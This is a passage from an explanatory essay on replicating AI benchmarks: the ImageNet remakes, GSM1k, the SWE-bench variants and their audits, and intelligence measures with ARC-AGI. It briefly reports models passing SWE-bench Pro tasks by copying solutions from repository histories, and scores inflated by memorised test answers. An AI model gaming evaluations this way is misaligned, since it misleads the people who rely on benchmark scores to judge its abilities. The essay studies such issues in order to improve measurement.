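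Each point of accuracy gained on the original ImageNet set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the equivalent figure for CIFAR-10 was about 1.7. Many people had suspected that any drop would come from years of tuning models against the same validation images, which might have made later models better at those particular pictures but not at recognising objects. In that case, later gains should have been smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that repeated use of the test set was an unlikely explanation. They acknowledged that it could still have added the same fixed amount to every model's drop, which a comparison of slopes would not detect.

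This left some difference between the old and new images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers tested several candidates:

- About 8% of the original test images were near-copies of others in the dataset, mostly ones that the models had seen in training. These could account for at most 1 point of the drop.
- Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest in each set. On average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones, so the new images did not seem harder for people.
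- A network trained to tell old images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

None of these tests revealed a cause, and the remake of CIFAR-10 still matches the original procedure more closely than the scores suggest. The experiment with students used only 115 new images, so it could have missed a modest difference.

### Three versions of the new ImageNet

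The ImageNet remake gave a better clue, because Recht and colleagues had a selection frequency for every candidate image. They built two more test sets from the same pool, changing only the rule for choosing images. They checked all three sets by eye and, as far as they could tell, the labels were correct. The same workers selected the original validation images with an average frequency of 0.71.

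| Version | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Choose at random among images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

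The choice of rule moved the average score by about 14 points, which is roughly the gap between the best and worst networks tested, leaving out AlexNet and a few small models of similar accuracy. A team with only the published procedure could have picked any of the three rules and believed it was following ImageNet's builders, who also kept images that a convincing majority of workers had selected. Depending on its choice, the team would have reported that models do much worse on new images than on the original ones, or slightly better.

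An exact definition of each class wouldn't have solved this problem, because one team could still choose large, well-lit goldfish and another could choose goldfish half hidden behind weeds. The ImageNet recipe lacked an exact rule for drawing images from the pool.

But it is puzzling that models did so much worse on the MatchedFrequency images in the table than on the originals. The MatchedFrequency images had a slightly higher average selection frequency, so they should have been slightly easier.

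### A biased match from ten votes

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to the matching step. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible annotators who would select it. Recht and colleagues could estimate it only roughly, from about ten votes per image. The errors in these estimates average out to zero for each image, but they still bias the match.

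Engstrom and colleagues explain this with two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads and the other fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that happened to land heads every time, as a "match" for the rigged ones. The two groups look identical on the recorded flips, but if the person flips the matched coins again, about half the flips will be tails.

ImageNet's builders had already filtered its original pictures for quality, while the new candidates came from unfiltered Flickr searches, which return many poor pictures. If an image from each source gets the same high score from ten annotators, the Flickr image is more likely to owe its score to luck.

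Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that 8 of 10 annotators accept an image. To estimate its true frequency, we also need to know how frequencies are spread in the pool it came from. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this, because Beta(a, b) works like a prior record of a acceptances and b rejections. After the vote, the expected true frequency is

(a + 8) / (a + b + 10)

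The expected true frequency is 16/20, or 0.80, for an image from a good pool described by Beta(8, 2), and 10/14, or about 0.71, for an image from a mixed pool described by Beta(2, 2). Both images have a measured frequency of 0.80, so matching on the measured values leaves the second image harder on average.

More annotators would shrink the gap. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the matched set is a mixture of images with the intended frequencies and images no better than the unfiltered pool. If the frequencies follow Beta(2, 2) in the pool and Beta(3, 2) in the original set, the unfiltered share is 4/(n + 4), where n is the number of annotators per image. This share never reaches zero, but it falls from about 29% with ten annotators to about 9% with forty.

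To check this on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes on each one. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set, which had appeared to lead by 2 points, now trailed by 4.5. Both figures were higher than in 2019, perhaps because Engstrom's team paid more and accepted only workers with good records. The change of workers might therefore have caused the reversal, but the team found the same bias in the 2019 votes. When they repeated the matching with five of the old votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

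They then estimated what the models would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by their 40-vote frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but this estimate still had some of the same bias because 40 votes are also a sample. Using a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. On this estimate, the flawed match explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%.

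Part of the remaining 3.6 points may come from the same source. The model does not account for some annotators accepting more images than others, whatever they are shown. The original images were also selected twice, by workers around 2010 and again by the later workers, while the new images were selected only by the later workers. Any change in what workers counted as a good example would favour the originals. Engstrom and colleagues couldn't measure this without knowing more about both groups.

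Their correction also weakens one of the earlier findings. In their data, it lowers the slope of the line relating new scores to old ones from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. There is no longer clear evidence that later models gained more on the new images, though there is still no sign that they gained less. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, because that remake did not match images on annotators' votes, and the drops in its scores are still unexplained.

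The two teams agree that models do worse on images with lower selection frequencies, but they disagree about why the new set contained more of them. Recht and colleagues suspected small variations in how people had annotated the images. Engstrom and colleagues showed that the matching would have produced harder images even if the annotators had behaved identically. They could find this error only because they distinguished the true selection frequency from the share observed in ten votes. A strict operationist would have defined selection frequency as that observed share, and by that definition the sets matched without bias.

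### GSM1k: a remake to catch memorised answers

A further worry about old test sets is that a language model may score well by remembering the answers, because the internet text developers train it on can include a benchmark's questions and answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues built a replacement set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to find out how much this had inflated scores on GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

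The team, at Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, showed human annotators three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new ones that needed the same number of steps. The annotators were not allowed to use language models or paraphrase the examples. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. This check and a final quality check left 1,375 of the 2,108 problems. The team then dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because language models have more trouble with larger numbers.

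Another way to get fresh questions is procedural generation, in which a program changes the numbers in existing problems. Zhang and colleagues decided against this because it covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. Writing new ones by hand covers more, but it makes the similarity of the two sets harder to guarantee. The team checked it in three ways:

- Annotators looked at five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.83% of the time in 1,205 attempts, when guessing would give 20%. The excess is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance.
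- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems were no harder. With so few people, though, the true difference could be in either direction.
- Two older language models, which could not have trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. Neither is strong at arithmetic, so they had little accuracy to lose.

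The researchers called the two sets highly similar but not identical in distribution. Some models' scores did not fall at all, which provides a fourth check.

The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, scored about the same on both sets, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new one. With about 1,200 problems in each test, the standard error of the difference between a model's two scores is about 1.6 points at 80% accuracy. An 8-point drop is therefore much larger than chance would explain, though a 2-point drop for a single model could easily be chance.

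Every model's score fell by a similar amount on the new ImageNet test set, which suggested that the new images were harder. If the GSM1k problems were also harder than the originals, the leading models' scores should have fallen too, unless those models were so strong that the extra difficulty made no difference. Their scores held steady while others fell, so the more likely cause is something about the models whose scores fell.

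Memorisation explains part of the drop in scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test problems, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would imply a stronger correlation of 0.6.) But one of the models with the largest drops, a version of Mistral trained further on maths, assigned the test text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a very high probability, and their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. Developers can also inflate a score without any test questions leaking into the training data, for instance by training on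 very similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

A model whose score dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. The company seems unlikely to have kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen some of the answers.

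These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. By June 2024, reported scores for the top models on GSM8K already exceeded 95%, which made them hard to tell apart. To stop GSM1k from leaking as well, the team kept it private and promised to release it by June 2025. Until then, other researchers could read the annotators' instructions and 50 sample problems but could not check the rest.

### Preserved rankings as a weaker form of replication

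The ImageNet remake reproduced the order of the models but not their original scores. This is a weaker form of replication, but it is enough for many purposes. An engineer choosing between two networks, for example, needs to know which is better, and the two usually rank in the same order on both test sets.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the network gets the image right with probability Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If all the images in a test are equally hard, a network whose skill exceeds the difficulty by 1 will score 84%, and one whose skill exceeds it by 0.5 will score 69%. If a second team's images are harder by 0.4, the scores become 73% and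 54%. Both networks lose more than 10 points and stay in the same order. The better network loses less, so a slope above 1 can come from the shape of the curve alone.

Rankings are less reliable between models with similar scores. The 2019 study covered models with original accuracies from 21% to 83%, and almost any sensible test would give a similar order over such a wide range. Near the top, the model that ranked first on the original set, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the model that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images. A company that announces a record by half a point is relying on the kind of comparison that the new test set did not confirm.

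A ranking of models also can't support claims that depend on their actual scores. Researchers had reported that image classifiers surpassed human accuracy on ImageNet. Such a claim requires testing humans and models on images of the same difficulty, and it may not hold on a harder selection. The students' results on CIFAR-10 suggest that a new selection of images can be harder for models but just as easy for people.

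More recent datasets deliberately depart from the ImageNet recipe. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes two, LAIONet by Shirali and Hardt (2025) and ImageNot by Salaudeen and Hardt (2026), as alternatives with a different distribution of images. As in the 2019 remake, absolute performance dropped a lot while the rankings stayed stable. For ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt took six prominent learning algorithms that had each improved results on ImageNet, retrained them on the new dataset, and found similar gains from one algorithm to the next. This showed that the training methods kept their order on a new dataset, whereas the 2019 remake only gave new images to models already trained on ImageNet.

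ImageNot gives better evidence than a faithful copy that the progress on ImageNet was real, because a quirk of the original recipe would be unlikely to favour the same algorithms on a dataset built differently. But stable rankings are poor evidence that a recipe is complete, because Salaudeen and Hardt got the same ranking without following ImageNet's steps. A team that tries to follow those steps and gets the same ranking may still have missed something important. To find out, it has to compare the scores, as Recht and colleagues did.

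## SWE-bench: a coding test defined by a script

SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) tests whether a language model can repair real programs. The model receives a program's code and a report of a fault in it, and has to fix the fault by changing the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* (2023) from public records of how programmers had solved the same problems. The best model in their original tests, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the best score on a filtered version was 80.9%.

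Most of the procedure for building SWE-bench is written as a program, which other teams have since run on new material. The team that rebuilt ImageNet, by contrast, had to guess some of the original settings.

### From a pull request to a test item

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code, and each project there has a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, which is a numbered entry describing it. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues turned these records into tasks in five steps:

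1. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular repositories of code in the language Python, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib.
2. They kept merged pull requests that mentioned solving an issue, with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and that edited a file with a word like "test" in its path. This left 11,407.
3. A script split each pull request in two. The changes to test files became the task's tests, and the other changes became the reference solution, or gold patch. The text of the issue became the task description.
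4. They installed the old code and ran the tests without the gold patch and then with it. They kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second time.
5. They dropped tasks whose tests called functions or classes that the gold patch had introduced, because nobody could guess the names from the issue.

The last two steps left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the issue and the old code but not the tests, and outputs a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Fail-to-pass tests, which went from failing to passing, check whether the patch solves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check that it hasn't broken anything else. The patch counts as correct if every test in both groups passes. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

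This rule determines only whether a patch passes one set of tests, which a programmer wrote to accompany one particular solution. SWE-bench has no separate condition for what it means to fix an issue, so its definition is procedural. The procedure is unusually precise, which makes it look like a formal criterion.

### Why code is easier to rerun than instructions

SWE-bench's script decides whether a change includes tests by checking for a word in the file's path. The rule is crude, but it gives the same answer every time, and another team can read it in the code. Annotators told to keep "changes that include tests" would each have to decide whether a corrected typo in a test file counted. A script of this kind would also have shown ImageNet's missing agreement thresholds. Producing new tasks with a script also takes less work than remaking a benchmark by hand, as was done for GSM1k.

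Jimenez and colleagues still did some of the work by hand. A program needs an environment with the right versions of Python and the other software it depends on, so they created one for each release of each project by reading its documentation. Environments also go out of date, because installation tools fetch the newest version of a dependency unless another is specified, and old code may not work with it. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes how it runs a later, 500-task version of the benchmark. It uses only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own computers.

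Other teams have adapted the method to several programming languages. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists versions for Java, Rust and the languages used for iPhone apps, among others.

### SWE-bench Verified: the same tasks after a human check

The first major revision removed tasks that seemed unfair and kept the original tests and pass rule for the rest. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's builders and hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). In one, the issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting, but a solution passes only if it displays a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

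Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either scale, or if it had another major fault. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and in all 68.3% failed the review. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. It also released new software for running the tests in containers, which are packaged environments that behave the same on different computers.

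The score of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified.

### Fresh tasks from the same recipe

Verified is a subset of the original tasks, so it doesn't show what happens when someone repeats the collection procedure. Two teams repeated it in 2025. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) reused SWE-bench's collection script, improved how it links issues to pull requests, and applied it to issues opened since January 2024. The first release of their benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, has 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. It keeps the fail-to-pass requirement and the pass rule, but a language model now sets up the environments by installing the software, running its tests and trying again after errors. The team planned monthly updates so that researchers could test models on issues newer than the models' training data.

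Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, also kept the tests from pull requests and automated the installation. They started with about 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, 294 of which form their benchmark. To standardise the test, they run each model five times with the same agent software, the program through which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code.

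Scores fell sharply on both new sets. With the same agent software and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20% of Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven models on Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025, and all seven did worse on the new tasks. A version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, the models' ranking hardly changed. Two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and in both pairs the gap on the new tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

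Both teams suspected contamination, meaning that models had benefited from seeing the old tasks in training. However, they compared their new tasks with Verified, from which people had removed unfair tasks. GPT-4o's score had doubled from the unfiltered tasks to Verified, so scores on the new tasks may be halved only because those tasks lack the same human review. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which can lower scores.

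Zhang and colleagues report that Claude solved 22.96% of the 216 new tasks from repositories that SWE-bench had also used, and 18.89% of the 1,103 from other repositories. They take this as a sign that models and agents are tuned to the old repositories, but the difference is about 4 points with a standard error of about 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. To separate the effect of contamination from that of unfair tasks, someone would have to put the new tasks through the same human review as the old ones and then compare scores.

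### SWE-bench Pro: longer tasks and more detailed instructions

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) changed more of the procedure. The team at Scale AI, which also made GSM1k, assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. They published 731 and kept the rest private, including 276 from start-up companies' code. The tasks still use fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests but require longer solutions, which average 107 lines across about four files. The public tasks come only from repositories whose licences the team expected to discourage companies from training on the code.

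They also had people rewrite the task descriptions, check the tests for relevance, and add a list of requirements. Where the tests use particular names for functions or classes, the description now includes those names. For instance, one task is to add Google Books as a source of information for an online library catalogue. The requirements include the new function's name and specify that the program should log a warning if a search returns more than one book.

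Without the added requirements and names, GPT-5's score on the public tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to tests rejecting valid solutions that used other names or designs. This probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also specify what to build, so they may make the work itself easier. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

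### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a new review of the benchmark, which the company had helped create. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on Verified and picked out 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked any faults they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

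In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one pylint task import get_annotation, a function that the gold patch introduced and the issue never mentions. The fifth step of the published procedure should have removed this task, but it was still in the dataset. A team that wrote its own script from the paper's description might therefore get a different set of tasks from a team that ran the original code.

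In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy solved three issues. The task describes only the third, but the tests cover all three, so models often failed even when they made the requested repair. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

If OpenAI's judgements are right, about 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) are flawed, so at least 16% of the 500 tasks in Verified are. The audit can't give a rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model fail, so they were bound to be more common in this sample than among the other 362 tasks. Those tasks may have flaws too. If a test is so lenient that it accepts a wrong solution, a model can pass it consistently, and the task would then never have been audited.

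OpenAI also found signs of contamination. It used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced the gold patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

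### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731. Software agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. A parallel review, in which five engineers looked at each flagged task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

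Unlike the 59.4%, these are shares of all the public tasks, because the filter covered every one. They could still be too low if the filter missed flawed tasks among the other 445. The two reviews also weren't fully independent, since both started from the same 286 tasks and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

OpenAI carried out both audits itself, and because the benchmarks rank its own models, it has a reason to blame the tasks those models fail. But it also criticised a benchmark it had helped to build, reported contamination in its own model and reversed its own advice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on LessWrong, offers some outside support. It includes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures also count tasks whose tests are too lenient. The engineers chose this as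 the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Without these tasks, OpenAI's figures come to roughly 23% and 25%, close to the top of the outside range.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' stored histories, and the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for that reason.

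### Passing the tests and fixing the issue

A patch can fix an issue and fail the tests, or pass the tests without fixing the issue. Suppose that a model truly fixes a share s of the issues, that the tests reject a share a of its correct patches, and that they accept a share b of its wrong ones. Its score will be

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If s is 0.70, a is 0.15 and b is 0.10, the score is 0.595 + 0.03, or 62.5%. Suppose a second team runs the same script on similar repositories. The script again collects tests that programmers wrote for their own solutions, so a and b will probably be about the same, and the model will again score about 62.5%. The two benchmarks would pass Cronbach's duplicate-construction experiment, and both would understate the model's ability by about 7.5 percentage points.

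Agreement between the two scores would hide this shared error, as it would if two teams both listed 91 as prime. The audits suggest that this is a problem in practice. SWE-bench Pro has different repositories, longer tasks and tests that people had checked, yet OpenAI found the same kinds of fault in it as in Verified. The company says this is because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live also take their tests from pull requests.

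The errors can also change how models rank. Suppose model A fixes 70% of the issues and model B fixes 75%. A reproduces some of the projects' function names from its training data, so the tests reject only 5% of its correct patches, compared with 15% of B's. If b is 0.10 for both, A scores 69.5% and B scores about 66%, although B fixes more issues.

### How far filtering and better tests can help

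A defender of SWE-bench can reply that flawed tests are a reason to improve the procedure rather than abandon it. There is evidence that human filtering helps. GPT-4o scored higher on Verified, but this could have been because Verified has a larger share of easy tasks. To check, OpenAI compared scores within groups of tasks that developers had estimated would take similar amounts of time. Average scores also rose within these groups, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. We would expect this if the filter had removed unfair tasks at every level of difficulty.

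The reviewers also removed some tasks that a model could solve. If GPT-4o solved about 33% of the tasks that passed review and 16% overall, it must have solved roughly 8% of those that failed. OpenAI expected this when it chose to remove any task that received one bad rating out of three.

Yet all of the about 82 flawed tasks in the February audit had passed this strict review by three developers. The audit's engineers had an advantage because they looked only at tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed. This suggests that reviewers find more faults when they can study failed solutions as well as the tests.

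The developers' main question about the tests was also whether they would reject valid solutions. A general comment field was the only place they could report tests that were too easy to pass. In OpenAI's example of a good task, a SymPy function crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and the new test checks that same expression. A patch that handled this expression but still crashed on similar ones would pass.

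Automating the review is harder. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on the developers' ratings to predict whether a task's tests were fair. The model was right on 67% of 413 examples, compared with the 56% it would have got by always giving the more common answer.

SWE-bench Pro's more detailed descriptions are another way to narrow the gap, since a model that knows the required names is less likely to fail for choosing different ones. But they also change what the benchmark measures. Programmers often have to work out what a vague report means before acting on it, and Deng and colleagues say their main scores reflect how well a model implements a detailed request, not how well it resolves ambiguity.

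## Intelligence: formal measures and the ARC-AGI tests

The builders of SWE-bench never stated an exact condition for fixing an issue. Intelligence seems a much vaguer concept, yet researchers have given it at least two mathematical definitions. Nobody can compute either one, so researchers still have to build intelligence tests for AI systems some other way. The ARC-AGI puzzles were introduced alongside one of these definitions, and in September 2026 their builders published two very different scores for the same model.

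### A sum over every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of machine intelligence that was formal, objective and practical to test. They treated intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions, such as a maze or a game. Their measure is

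Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer.

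The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. An agent that is good at only one complicated game therefore gets almost no credit. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to cover a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

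The measure can't be computed because there is no general method for finding K. Suppose the shortest known program for an environment has 30 bits. There are about a billion shorter bit strings, and one of them might be a program that does the same job. We could run them all, but after any length of time some would still be running without having produced any output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out in every case whether another program will ever finish. We can improve an estimate of K by finding shorter programs, but in general we can't tell whether we have found the shortest. Entailment in first-order logic has the same limitation.

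K also depends on the reference computer. If switching to another computer shortens an environment's program by 10 bits, that environment's weight grows by a factor of 1,024. Two researchers who use the same formula with different reference computers could therefore rank the same two agents differently.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition was not straightforward. They replaced the infinite sum with a random sample of programs, each serving as an environment. To do this they had to choose a programming language and decide how long each agent would play, so even a test based closely on the formula needed a procedure.

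### Chollet's definition: skill for a given amount of help

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) rejected the idea of a single absolute scale of intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is as specialised as the human body. For example, people navigate well in two dimensions but very badly in four. Any measure therefore needs to state the scope of tasks it covers, and the only scope we can sensibly assess at present is the one that matters to humans.

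He also argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into a program, as IBM did with its chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, and experience is what it learns from practising.

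His formula, in simplified notation, is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that the system has to reach on a task, and ω is the value that we place on the task. The sum runs over the possible courses of training that would bring the system to that level, each with probability p. The other three terms all compare program lengths. Take the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

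- P, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the system already has at the start.
- E, for experience, is the share that it gains from training. Data that repeat what it already knows add nothing.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing when we have both the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that does best on the training examples. It is high when a rule that fits the examples perfectly is of little use in the test.

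In a hypothetical example, two systems reach the same skill on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long, so an ordinary accuracy score would rank them as equal. The first system starts with 20 of those bits, gains 30 from training and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. Leaving out ω and θ, the task contributes 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8, to its intelligence. The second system starts with 80 bits because its developers trained it in advance on thousands of similar tasks. It gains 5 more and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.1, so the task contributes only 0.1/(0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.12.

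The formula is exact, but it relies on shortest programs, so it has the same problem as Legg and Hutter's measure. It also requires knowing how many bits of information about a given task a system starts with, and nobody can measure that in a neural network with billions of parameters.

Chollet said he wanted a definition of intelligence that researchers could act on, and did not claim to have found the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

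### The first ARC tasks: handmade under a list of priors

Chollet published the formula with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet made all 1,000 tasks by hand and kept 200 private.

He did not calculate P, E, GD or I for any of the tasks. Instead, he limited the knowledge that a task could require. The permitted list came from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth. It has four parts:

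- Objects hold together, persist over time and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

A task could show one shape chasing another, but it could not use an arrow to indicate direction, because people learn what arrows mean. Language, concepts such as "cat", and games like chess were also excluded. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists had not settled exactly which knowledge is innate.

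In effect, Chollet tried to hold priors and experience roughly constant across test takers instead of measuring them. Every solver sees the same few examples and is supposed to start with the same basic knowledge. He admitted that he had not quantified the remaining factor, generalisation difficulty. A second team could check a new task against the list of priors, but the formula would not help it decide whether the task was hard enough or too similar to an old one. ARC-AGI-1 therefore has a formal criterion for intelligence and a procedure for building the test, but only Chollet's judgement connects them.

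### What the definition still did

The definition gave Chollet a reason to exclude tasks that other researchers were treating as milestones. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably. Chollet pointed out that even a lookup table could master a game if developers could generate unlimited practice. The table would find the stored situation most like the current one and repeat the action filed with it. A high score on such a game is weak evidence of intelligence, because the developers can make E as large as they like.

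The definition also explains why a rising ARC-AGI score is hard to interpret without knowing how a system was trained. The best entry in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of operations that its programmers had written. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98.5% for its model GPT-6 Astra. Between those results, companies may have trained their models on very large numbers of similar puzzles.

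*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded, describes how this could work. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same format, solves them, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process millions of times. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids of plain numbers. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or its colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as in ARC-AGI's colour code. The model had therefore probably seen ARC-AGI material, but the test does not show how much its score depended on that material. In Chollet's terms, such training raises P, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence.

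None of this requires the formula, since anyone who accepted Chollet's one-sentence definition could have excluded chess and worried about training data. The formula does make it clearer that hand-coded knowledge and knowledge learned from data count against a system in the same units.

In Chollet's formal set-up, an intelligent system produces a "skill program" that can handle new cases of a task, but ARC-AGI-1 usually requires only a single output grid. *PotARCin* (2026) addresses this gap by testing whether models that solve an ARC-AGI-1 task have acquired a rule they can reuse in closely related cases.

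### ARC-AGI-2: selecting and matching tasks with human testers

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but required more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a task, compared with about 30 for the original tasks.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes all versions of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". To check that people could solve the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the foundation asked more than 400 members of the public with no special training to try them, and each task it kept was solved by at least two of them. It used the testers' results to make the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets about equally hard for people. The semi-private set is for testing companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The private set is for the foundation's competition.

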